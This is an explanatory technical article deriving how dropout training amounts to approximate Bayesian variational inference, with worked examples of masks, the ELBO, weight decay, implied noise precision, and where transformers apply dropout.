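# Dropout as Approximate Bayesian Inference, and Whether Attention Dropout Can Be Read the Same Way

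## What are dropout, a Bayesian posterior and attention?

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step. It was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a large network learns chance patterns in its training data that don't recur in new data. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) argued that dropout training is already a form of approximate Bayesian inference, and that one can estimate the model's uncertainty by keeping dropout on at prediction time and measuring how much repeated predictions for the same input vary.

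An ordinary classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax, and users often treat the top probability as a measure of confidence. Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that this is a mistake, because a network can assign a probability near 1 to some class for an input far from all its training data if the fitted function keeps rising in that direction. Bayesian methods address this problem directly but usually require a lot of computation. Interpreting dropout as approximate Bayesian inference had practical appeal because many trained networks already used dropout.

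Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, can also use dropout. Some of it acts inside the attention mechanism, on numbers that are not trained parameters, so it isn't obvious that an argument about parameters applies to it.

### How dropout works

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of trained weights, adds trained offsets called biases, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. Each resulting number is the output of one unit. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure that draws a new mask for each training example. The mask is a list of random zeros and ones with one entry per unit, and each entry is 1 with keep probability $p$, independently of the others. The procedure multiplies the units' outputs by the mask, then computes both the prediction and the weight update on the thinned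 network that remains. Srivastava and colleagues found $p = 0.5$ close to optimal for hidden units across a wide range of networks, and around 0.8 better for input units.

A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ thinned networks, so any particular one is trained very rarely, if ever. They all share the same weights, which makes the scheme computationally feasible.

Masking also reduces the next layer's input, on average to $p$ times what it would be without dropout. The original fix was to turn dropout off at prediction time and multiply each unit's outgoing weights by $p$. The alternative is to divide the surviving outputs by $p$ during training and leave the weights unchanged afterwards. The two methods are equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are scaled to match.

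On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues reported that dropout cut the error of a standard network from 1.60% to 1.35%. With a different non-linearity and a cap on the size of the weights, a dropout network of more than 65 million parameters reached 0.95% with only 60,000 training images. For linear regression, they showed that dropout averaged over masks is exactly least squares plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty is heavier for inputs that vary more, and its strength, $(1-p)/p$, vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. No such formula is available for deep networks.

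They also tested how well switching dropout off and rescaling approximates averaging the predictions of all the thinned networks. For comparison, they sampled random masks at test time and averaged the resulting predictions. On MNIST, it took about 50 random passes to match the shortcut's error, and further passes made little difference. Gal and Ghahramani later used the same sampling procedure, but kept the spread of the predictions as well as the average. They gave the procedure its usual name, MC dropout (MC for Monte Carlo, meaning estimation by random sampling).

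The Bayesian reading rests on a small piece of algebra. Take a layer with two units whose outputs are 3 and 5, feeding a weight matrix $W$ with two rows:

$$hW = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ 4 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}26 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now draw the mask $z = (1, 0)$, which drops the second unit:

$$(h\circ z)W = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ 4 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & -3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

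The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Setting the second unit to zero gives the same output as setting the second row of $W$ to zero, because the second unit's value is multiplied only by that row. In general $(h \circ z)W = h\,(\mathrm{diag}(z)\,W)$, where $\mathrm{diag}(z)$ is the matrix with the mask along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) use this form in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. In the main paper they write the weight matrix on the left of the input, so dropping a unit sets a column to zero instead, but the difference is only notational.

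The four possible masks in this example give outputs of $(26, 2)$, $(6, -3)$, $(20, 5)$ and $(0, 0)$. At $p = 0.5$ the masks are equally likely, so the average output is $(13, 1)$, exactly half the intact output. Multiplying the weights by $p$ therefore gives the average output over the masks, though only approximately when the network applies a non-linear function.

So noise on units can be rewritten as noise on weights. Each pass through a dropout network uses a randomly drawn set of weight matrices, and Bayesian inference also treats the weight matrices as random.

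### Beliefs about weights

Ordinary training picks one setting of the weights. Bayesian inference keeps a probability distribution over all the settings and updates it as data arrive. Write $\omega$ for the network's weights, $X$ for the training inputs and $Y$ for the outputs observed with them. The prior $p(\omega)$ expresses which settings are plausible before any data, the likelihood $p(Y \mid X, \omega)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if $\omega$ were the true setting, and Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

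$$p(\omega \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,p(\omega)}{p(Y \mid X)}, \qquad p(Y \mid X) = \int p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,p(\omega)\,d\omega.$$

To predict the output $y^*$ for a new input $x^*$, one averages over every setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, X, Y) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\,p(\omega \mid X, Y)\,d\omega.$$

As a toy example, suppose $y = wx$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where the weight $w$ is either 1 or 2, with prior probability 0.5 each. The observation $x = 1$, $y = 1.8$ fits $w = 2$ a little better, so the posterior probabilities are about 0.57 for $w = 2$ and 0.43 for $w = 1$. At $x = 10$, the two values of $w$ give predictions of 10 and 20. Weighted by the posterior probabilities, these predictions have a mean of about 15.7 and a standard deviation of about 4.9.

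With two candidate weights, the denominator $p(Y \mid X)$, known as the evidence, is a sum of two terms. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the evidence is an integral with an exact solution, so *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) counts linear models among the easy cases. The evidence is hard to compute for a neural network because it integrates over every possible configuration of the parameters (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). The network's output depends on those parameters through many layers of non-linear functions, so there is no formula for the integral. Evaluating it on a grid is also infeasible, since ten values for each of a million weights would give $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points.

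### Measuring the distance to the posterior

Variational inference gets round the integral by choosing a simpler family of distributions $q(\omega)$ and looking for the member closest to the posterior. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(\omega) - \log p(\omega)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over draws of $\omega$ from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric: with $q$ in the first place, a $q$ that puts probability where $p$ has almost none pays heavily, while a $q$ that overlooks a region $p$ considers likely may pay rather little.

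Computing this divergence from $q$ to the posterior looks impossible, since the posterior is the thing nobody can compute. Three lines of algebra get past the obstacle. Substitute Bayes' theorem for the posterior and regroup:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\omega \mid X, Y)\big) &= \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\omega) - \log p(\omega \mid X, Y)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\omega) - \log p(Y \mid X, \omega) - \log p(\omega)\big] + \log p(Y \mid X) \\
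&= \log p(Y \mid X) - \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\omega)\big)\Big\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The quantity in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is higher when weights drawn from $q$ explain the data well, and its second penalises a $q$ that is far from the prior. The log evidence does not depend on $q$, so any change in $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from $q$ to the posterior by the same amount. The divergence can't be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, which is why it is called a lower bound.

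In the toy model, the log evidence is about $-1.078$. If $q$ leaves both weights at a half, the ELBO is about $-1.089$. The gap of about 0.011 is exactly the KL divergence from this $q$ to the true posterior.

Maximising the ELBO finds the best approximation to the posterior within the chosen family. If no distribution in that family resembles the posterior, the approximation will be poor even when the optimisation works well. In a real network the log evidence is unknown, so we can't tell from the ELBO alone how far the approximation is from the posterior.

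### Two kinds of uncertainty

At $x = 10$ the toy model is unsure for two reasons. It does not know whether $w$ is 1 or 2, and even if it did, each observation would carry noise of variance 1. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model. The second is observation noise, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. For a regression network whose noise has the same variance everywhere, the variance of a prediction splits cleanly between them:

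$$\mathrm{Var}[y^*] = \tau^{-1} + \mathrm{Var}_{\omega}\big[\hat y(x^*, \omega)\big].$$

Here $\hat y(x^*, \omega)$ is the network's output under weights $\omega$, the second variance is taken over the posterior, and $\tau$ is the noise precision, which is one divided by the noise variance. The toy example has $\tau = 1$, so noise contributes 1 to the total variance and uncertainty about $w$ contributes about 24.

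More data should shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined this way, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the model, yet no amount of further data from the same source reduces it. A single observation from elsewhere removes it entirely. The boundary between the two terms also depends on the choice of model, since a richer model may find structure in what another treats as irreducible noise (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026). Still, it is reasonable to test an uncertainty estimate by checking whether its epistemic part falls when new data bear on the question.

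Gal and Ghahramani's derivation also uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under this distribution, a function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A covariance function sets how strongly the values at any two inputs are related, which determines properties such as how smooth a typical function is.

### Attention, and where transformers use dropout

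A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a vector of numbers for each position. Self-attention is the step at which information passes between positions. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, now meaning a single input sequence instead of a training set. Trained matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn it into queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$. In the formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced with the transformer, the output is

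$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

with $d_k$ the length of each query and key vector.

$QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of positions, which is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops these scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors, which would push the softmax into a range where training is very slow. The scaled scores are called attention logits. The softmax exponentiates them and divides by the total for each query, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The results are the attention weights, which sum to one for each query. The output at a position is the average of the value vectors, weighted by that position's attention weights. A transformer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. The original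 transformer used eight.

Attention weights are intermediate results that the network computes anew for each input sequence. They are easy to confuse with the entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which are also called weights but are parameters that training fixes and that stay the same for every input.

Transformers have usually applied dropout in several places. Vaswani and colleagues applied it to the output of each sub-layer (attention, or the small feed-forward network that follows it) before adding that output back to the sub-layer's input. They also applied it at the network's input, to the sum of the token vectors and the vectors that encode position. Their base model had a keep probability of 0.9. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) lists another standard site, the attention weights, where attention-weight dropout acts after the softmax and before the multiplication by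 $V$. The reference code for *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, the attention routine in the PyTorch software library, follows the same order, with dropout off by default. Logit dropout, which is less common, sets randomly chosen logits to minus infinity before the softmax. The causal mask that keeps a language model from using later tokens also sets logits to minus infinity, but its positions are fixed in advance rather than random.

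Dropout has become less common in the largest models. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) observe that BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, were all trained with a keep probability of 0.9, whereas recent open models such as LLaMA report no dropout. A model that sees its training text only once has little chance to overfit. When Liu and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, the ones without it did better. They kept dropout for fine-tuning, where a model goes over a small data set several times. The Bayesian reading reinterprets dropout training, so as it stands it can't apply to a network trained without dropout.

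MC dropout resembles Bayesian prediction in that both average the predictions of randomly drawn weight matrices, but a Bayesian draws them from the posterior, while MC dropout produces them by erasing rows at random. Srivastava and colleagues noted the resemblance in 2014. They wrote that dropout weights all its thinned networks equally, while a Bayesian network weights each model by the prior and by its fit to the data, which they called "the more correct approach". On a small genetics data set, a Bayesian network scored 623 bits, a dropout network 567 and a standard network 440, where higher is better. Although dropout weights its networks equally, its predictions still depend on the data, because training sets the numbers in the rows that the masks keep or erase. This leaves open when random masking amounts to sampling from a distribution that represents beliefs about the weights.

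## How does dropout training come to minimise a KL divergence?

Gal and Ghahramani chose an approximate posterior $q$ from which a random draw is, in effect, a set of weight matrices with some rows set to zero. They showed that maximising the ELBO over distributions of this form is the same optimisation problem as ordinary dropout training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Raising the ELBO lowers the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, so on this account anyone who trains a network this way is doing variational inference, even unintentionally.

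They stated that a network of any depth, with any non-linearity and with dropout before every layer of weights, is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation to the probabilistic deep Gaussian process". They stressed that they make no simplifying assumptions about how dropout is used, and that the result covers any architecture that uses dropout as it appears in practice. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) went a little further and concluded that a network already trained with dropout is a Bayesian neural network and has all the properties of one.

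The equivalence is between two objective functions. Some of the steps from one to the other are exact, one replaces an average with an unbiased random estimate, and a few are approximations. All of them appear in a network with one hidden layer and squared loss.

### The model

The network takes a row vector $x$ of $Q$ inputs, has $K$ hidden units and produces $D$ outputs:

$$\hat y(x, \omega) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{K}}\;\phi(xW_1 + b)\,W_2.$$

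Here $\phi$ is the non-linear function and $b$ holds the biases of the hidden units. The input weights $W_1$ have one row per input and one column per hidden unit, and the output weights $W_2$ have one row per hidden unit and one column per output. The factor $\sqrt{1/K}$ stops the typical output from growing as hidden units are added. The unknowns are $\omega = \{W_1, W_2, b\}$.

Every unknown has a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The entries of $W_1$ have prior variance $1/l^2$, and those of $W_2$ and $b$ have prior variance 1. The prior length-scale $l$ expresses how quickly we expect the function to vary. A large $l$ makes large input weights improbable, and a network with small input weights computes a smooth, slowly changing function. Gal points out that using a length-scale of $l$ is equivalent to dividing all the inputs by $l$ and using a length-scale of 1, so $l$ has the same units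 as the inputs.

The model also assumes that each observed output equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/\tau$. The log-likelihood of one data point is therefore

$$\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega) = \frac{D}{2}\log\frac{\tau}{2\pi} - \frac{\tau}{2}\,\|y_n - \hat y(x_n, \omega)\|^2,$$

so maximising the likelihood means minimising squared error. This is exact. Nothing in the model drops anything: it is a plain network with unknown weights and noisy observations, and dropout enters only through the choice of $q$.

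### An approximate posterior made of masks

Row $i$ of $W_1$ contains the $K$ weights that multiply input $i$. Gal and Ghahramani give this row a mixture of two narrow Gaussians,

$$q(w_i) = p\;\mathcal N(m_i, \sigma^2 I) + (1-p)\;\mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\mathcal N(m, \sigma^2 I)$ is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. With probability $p$ the row lands close to $m_i$, and otherwise it lands close to zero. The rows of $W_2$ have the same kind of distribution. The biases have a single Gaussian with mean $m_b$ and the same $\sigma$. All the rows are independent of one another under $q$.

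Stack the vectors $m_i$ into a matrix $M_1$. Then one can draw from this distribution by flipping a coin for each row and adding a little noise:

$$W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(z_1)\,M_1 + \sigma\,\varepsilon_1,$$

where $z_1$ is a mask with keep probability $p$ and $\varepsilon_1$ is a matrix of standard Gaussian numbers. This is an exact rewriting of the mixture. Apart from the small noise term, it is the matrix with erased rows that appeared in the two-unit example of dropout.

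The mixture applies to a whole row because dropping an input removes all $K$ of its weights at once. The weights in a row are therefore strongly correlated under $q$. Many earlier variational methods for neural networks gave each weight its own independent Gaussian, and Gal suspects that they performed badly because they ignored such correlations. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) also emphasise the practical advantage of having fewer parameters. A Gaussian for every weight needs a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters, whereas the mixture needs only the matrix the network already has.

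The joint distribution over $W_1$ has up to $2^Q$ peaks, one for each mask. The peaks cannot vary independently, because the same $Q$ rows determine all their positions and $p$ determines their heights.

### The likelihood term: one mask per data point

The model treats the observations as independent given the weights, so the ELBO is

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\omega)\big).$$

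This is still exact, but each expectation averages over all $2^{Q+K}$ combinations of masks for the two layers, which is infeasible for all but very small networks. We can instead draw one set of weights $\hat\omega_n$ from $q$ for each data point and use $\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\omega_n)$ in place of its expectation. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over draws equals the expectation, although any single value may be far off.

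Each data point can have its own draw of the weights, even though the model has one $\omega$ for the whole data set, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Each term's expectation depends only on $q$, so separate draws change how noisy the total is but not its expected value. Mini-batches work for a similar reason. If a training step uses only $B$ randomly chosen points, multiplying their sum by $N/B$ gives an unbiased estimate of the sum over all $N$.

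The gradients are also unbiased, because the distribution of the masks depends on the fixed $p$ and not on the matrices being trained. Ordinary dropout code can therefore draw the masks first, differentiate the resulting loss and take a step. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, this noisy optimisation converges to the same optima as optimising the exact objective would. For a neural network these are usually local optima, so training may not reach the best $q$ in the family.

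In the two-unit example with $p = 0.5$, the four equally likely masks gave 26, 6, 20 and 0 for the first output. If the target is 13, the squared errors are 169, 49, 49 and 169, so the expected squared error is their average, 109. One random mask gives either 169 or 49, but the average over many draws approaches 109.

The average output in this example is 13, so the average prediction has no error at all. The whole 109 is the variance of the output across masks. In general,

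$$\mathbb E_q\,\|y - \hat y\|^2 = \|y - \mathbb E_q[\hat y]\|^2 + \mathbb E_q\,\|\hat y - \mathbb E_q[\hat y]\|^2,$$

so dropout training penalises both the error of the average prediction and the disagreement between masks at the training inputs. At inputs far from the training data there is no such pressure towards agreement.

### The KL term becomes weight decay

Both $q$ and the prior treat the rows as independent, so the KL divergence is a sum with one term per row. For a row of $W_1$ it has two parts:

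$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w_i)\,\|\,p(w_i)\big) = -\,H\big(q(w_i)\big) - \mathbb E_q\big[\log p(w_i)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log q$, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. The second part has an exact formula because the prior is Gaussian:

$$-\,\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(w_i)\big] = \frac{l^2}{2}\big(p\,\|m_i\|^2 + K\sigma^2\big) + \text{constant}.$$

The factor $p$ appears because the row is near $m_i$ only a fraction $p$ of the time. The rest of the time it is near zero, where the prior adds almost no penalty.

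The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula, and this is the main approximation in the derivation. Gal and Ghahramani assume that the two Gaussians hardly overlap. A draw then reveals which of the two it came from, and the entropy is that of one Gaussian plus that of the coin flip:

$$H\big(q(w_i)\big) \approx \frac{K}{2}\big(1 + \log 2\pi\sigma^2\big) - p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

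The trained row $m_i$ doesn't appear in this expression, so the only part of the KL term that affects the gradient with respect to $m_i$ is $\tfrac{p\,l^2}{2}\|m_i\|^2$, which is weight decay. For a row $m_i = (2, -1)$ with $p = 0.9$ and $l = 1$, it equals $0.45 \times 5 = 2.25$.

Gal and Ghahramani argue that the Gaussians do not overlap because the dimension is high. If the means of the Gaussians are random, the squared distance between them grows with the number of entries in the row, so a row with many entries has well-separated components. This argument applies only loosely to the network, because one of the two means is fixed at zero and the other results from training, so neither is random in the required sense. The rows of $W_2$ also have only $D$ entries, one for each output. Adding hidden units gives $W_2$ more rows without lengthening them, so in a regression with a single output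 each row has just one entry.

A small $\sigma$ solves both problems. Furuya, Kusumoto and colleagues (2022) bounded the error of this approximation in *Theoretical Error Analysis of Entropy Approximation for Gaussian Mixture*. The error depends on the distance between the two means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations, which is $\|m_i\|/2\sigma$ here, and it shrinks exponentially in the square of this ratio. For a row of length 1 and $\sigma = 0.01$, the ratio is 50 and the bound on the error is below $10^{-200}$. They also bounded the error in the gradients, which matters more for training than the error in the value, and confirmed the high-dimensional argument under explicit conditions on how widely the means are spread.

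The approximation fails for a row that training has pushed to zero. The two Gaussians then coincide, so the coin flip does not affect the weights, and the formula overstates the entropy by the entropy of the coin, about 0.33 at $p = 0.9$. Furuya and colleagues showed that the error cannot exceed half the number of components, so it is at most 1 for each row. When $\sigma$ is very small, only rows that are already negligible come close to this case.

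The biases have a single Gaussian each, so their KL term has an exact formula, which is $\tfrac12\|m_b\|^2$ plus a constant.

### Removing the Gaussian noise

A draw from $q$ still contains the noise $\sigma\varepsilon$, which real dropout doesn't have. Gal and Ghahramani get rid of it by making $\sigma$ as small as a computer can represent, and give $10^{-33}$ as an example. The sampled matrices are then

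$$\hat W_1 \approx \mathrm{diag}(\hat z_1)\,M_1, \qquad \hat W_2 \approx \mathrm{diag}(\hat z_2)\,M_2, \qquad \hat b \approx m_b,$$

and the sampled prediction $\hat y(x_n, \hat\omega_n)$ is the output of a dropout network. This step is an approximation on paper, though its effect is too small to show up in the arithmetic.

The KL divergence now contains a very large constant. Each row contributes a term $-K\log\sigma$, and at $\sigma = 10^{-33}$, $\log\sigma$ is about $-76$, so every weight adds about 76. A layer with 10,000 weights therefore adds about 760,000 to the KL divergence, whatever the data. This constant doesn't affect training because it doesn't depend on $M_1$ or $M_2$, but it grows without limit as $\sigma$ goes to zero. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge this and keep $\sigma$ at machine precision. Whether $\sigma$ can legitimately be taken to zero is a separate question.

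### Matching the two objectives

Putting the pieces together, and writing $\|M\|^2$ for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, the ELBO is approximately

$$-\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{n=1}^N\|y_n - \hat y(x_n, \hat\omega_n)\|^2 - \frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|M_1\|^2 - \frac{p}{2}\|M_2\|^2 - \frac12\|m_b\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Change the sign, drop the constant and divide by $\tau N$:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^N\|y_n - \hat y(x_n, \hat\omega_n)\|^2 + \frac{p\,l^2}{2\tau N}\|M_1\|^2 + \frac{p}{2\tau N}\|M_2\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau N}\|m_b\|^2.$$

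Ordinary dropout training with squared loss minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^N\|y_n - \hat y_n\|^2 + \lambda_1\|M_1\|^2 + \lambda_2\|M_2\|^2 + \lambda_3\|m_b\|^2,$$

with a fresh mask for every data point. The two expressions are identical when the weight-decay coefficients match. Dividing by $\tau N$ does not move the minimum, so this last step is exact, provided that $\tau$ stays fixed during training.

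Gal makes the same comparison by writing two training algorithms side by side, one that maximises the ELBO for a Bayesian network and one that trains a dropout network. They differ only in the gradient of the regularisation term and in an overall factor of $1/(N\tau)$. The two algorithms find the same matrices if the gradient of the KL term equals $N\tau$ times the gradient of the weight-decay penalty, which Gal calls the KL condition. The Gaussian prior satisfies this condition only approximately, because of the entropy step. Gal also mentions a discrete prior, over a finite set of possible weight values, that satisfies it exactly.

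The phrase "mathematically equivalent" can be understood to mean that the derivation makes no simplifying assumptions about dropout itself. It uses the same masks as practitioners do, drawn in the same way. The approximations are all on the Bayesian side, in the entropy, the size of $\sigma$ and the choice to look for the posterior among mixtures of this form.

The matching also requires the right amount of weight decay in each layer. Practitioners commonly use a single coefficient for the whole network and leave out the factor $\sqrt{1/K}$. Absorbing that factor into $W_2$ gives its entries a prior variance of $1/K$ and makes the matching coefficient $\lambda_2 = Kp/(2\tau N)$. With 100 hidden units and $l = 1$, this is 100 times the coefficient for $W_1$. Using the same coefficient for both layers therefore amounts to choosing a much wider prior for the output weights, under which typical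 outputs are ten times larger.

That isn't fatal, because one can give each layer its own length-scale and solve for it:

$$l_i^2 = \frac{2N\tau\lambda_i}{p_i}.$$

Every positive weight decay then corresponds to some Gaussian prior, though not necessarily one anyone would have chosen. A network trained with dropout but no weight decay has no such prior, because $\lambda_i = 0$ gives $l_i = 0$, which would be a Gaussian of infinite variance, and that isn't a probability distribution.

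### The noise level implied by the weight decay

Solving the first-layer match for $\tau$ gives the identity that people use when they turn a trained dropout network into a source of error bars:

$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

If $p = 0.9$, $l = 1$, $N = 1000$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, then $2N\lambda = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. The noise has variance $1/4.5 \approx 0.22$ and standard deviation about 0.47. The predictive variance at every input includes this noise variance, plus any variance in the network's output across dropout masks.

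The training outputs don't appear in the formula. If the real noise in the data had a standard deviation of 0.1, these settings would still imply 0.47. The identity gives the noise level at which a particular weight decay and a particular prior are consistent with each other, and it can't by itself reveal how noisy the data are. The answer moves a good deal with the settings:

| Change from the example | $\tau$ | Noise standard deviation |
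|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| $l = 2$ | 18 | 0.24 |
| $l = 0.5$ | 1.125 | 0.94 |
| $N = 2000$ | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.45 | 1.49 |
| Loss without the factor ½ | 9 | 0.33 |
| Surviving units divided by $p$ in training | 5.56 | 0.42 |

Doubling the data at a fixed $\lambda$ makes the implied noise larger, because $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to the average loss per data point. In a Bayesian model the prior counts once, however much data there is, so its weight relative to the average loss should fall as $1/N$. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed while $N$ grows therefore means strengthening the prior or assuming noisier data.

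The last two rows cover cases that are easy to get wrong with standard software. Many packages use the mean squared error without the factor of ½, and Gal notes that the 2 in the formula should then be removed. Many also divide the surviving units by $p$ during training. The stored weights are then $p$ times the matrix $M$ of the derivation, and because the decay acts on the stored weights, the same algebra gives $\tau = l^2/(2Np\lambda)$.

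In their regression experiments, Gal and Ghahramani used the identity in the opposite direction. They set $l$ to 0.01 for most data sets, based on the range of the data, searched for the $\tau$ that gave the best log-likelihood on held-out validation data, and then used the identity to calculate the weight decay. With $l = 0.01$, $p = 0.95$, $N = 1000$ and $\tau = 4.5$, this gives $\lambda \approx 10^{-8}$, which is hardly any decay. Gal's thesis describes the other order, in which one picks $\lambda$ by validation error and then computes $\tau$ for a chosen $l$. The noise level therefore comes either from validation data or from a belief about $l$, and dropout training doesn't learn it.

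### What training changes and what the user chooses

Training adjusts $M_1$, $M_2$ and $m_b$, the positions of the Gaussians. The user chooses $p$, $\sigma$, $\tau$ and $l$, which determine $\lambda$. Only the positions therefore vary in the search for the distribution closest to the posterior.

This has a consequence for the spread of $q$. A weight with trained value $m$ equals $m$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, ignoring the tiny $\sigma$. Its mean is $pm$ and its standard deviation is $|m|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The ratio of the two is

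$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{|\text{mean}|} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which is exactly one third at $p = 0.9$. It is one third for every non-zero weight in the layer, whether the data determine that weight precisely or say nothing about it, and whether there are a hundred data points or a million. A Gaussian approximation with its own variance for each weight could tell these cases apart.

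Gal's partial answer is that later layers can stretch or compress the randomness that comes out of earlier ones, so a network's predictions can have very different spreads at different inputs even though the relative spread of each weight is fixed. This doesn't show that the spread of predictions varies in the way a posterior would require, which has to be tested in experiments with MC dropout.

The simplified objective can't be used to learn the hand-set quantities, because it drops terms that depend on them: the entropy of the coin flip contains $p$, the entropy of the Gaussians contains $\log\sigma$, and the log-likelihood contains $\log\tau$. Changing $p$ also changes the distribution of the masks, so the simple gradient no longer suffices. Gal recommends choosing $p$ by a grid search on validation log-likelihood, and writes in the thesis that this is necessary for well-calibrated uncertainty.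 A keep probability that gave good accuracy in someone else's network is not necessarily the right one.

At $p = 1$ the mixture has a single component and every mask is all ones. The objective becomes ordinary training with weight decay, which finds the most probable weights under the posterior, at least locally. Gal and Ghahramani describe a network with dropout in only some layers as approximately Bayesian in those layers and a point estimate in the rest. Their full equivalence needs dropout before every weight layer, which they concede is not how people use it in practice. Their claim to cover dropout "exactly as it appears in practical applications" is therefore true of many networks only in this partial sense.

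### What the Gaussian process adds

The derivation above started with a finite network. Gal and Ghahramani start further back, with a Gaussian process whose covariance function is

$$k(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\,\phi(w^{\top}x + b)\,\phi(w^{\top}x' + b)\,dw\,db.$$

This is the product of a hidden unit's responses to $x$ and $x'$, averaged over all hidden units that could be drawn from the prior. Two inputs are strongly related if random hidden units tend to respond to both in the same way.

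They replace the integral with a Monte Carlo average over $K$ random hidden units, an approximation that improves as $K$ grows. For given hidden units, a Gaussian process with the averaged covariance function is exactly equivalent to a linear combination of those $K$ units with independent Gaussian output weights. This combination is the one-hidden-layer network with its factor of $\sqrt{1/K}$. The derivation then proceeds as before from the definition of $q$.

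Dropout training therefore targets the posterior of the finite model. For given hidden units, this model can produce only combinations of $K$ shapes, a restriction that the full Gaussian process need not have. The paper notes this in parentheses, describing the deep Gaussian process as "marginalised over its finite rank covariance function parameters". Researchers had known since the 1990s that a network with random Gaussian weights becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. Gal and Ghahramani remark that little follows from this limit about networks of ordinary size, and their own argument instead starts from the process and arrives at a network with $K$ units.

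The link to Gaussian processes helps in thinking about what the uncertainty should look like, because choosing a network's non-linearity and its prior over weights amounts to choosing a covariance function. The tanh function levels off for large inputs, while the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged) keeps growing. Gal and Ghahramani use this difference to explain why, in one of their regression examples, uncertainty far from the data grew in a ReLU network but stayed bounded in a tanh network. In the appendix, they also conclude that the dropout model is not calibrated, because a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on the chosen covariance function.

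The dropout objective can also be derived without a Gaussian process. In *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani put Gaussian priors directly on the weights of a finite network and keep the same $q$. The result is a Bayesian neural network with a variational approximation to its posterior. This derivation loses the connection to a covariance function, and with it a reason to prefer one prior to another, but it applies to networks with no obvious corresponding Gaussian process. They conclude that most of modern deep learning performs approximate Bayesian inference, since most networks of the time used dropout or similar noise.

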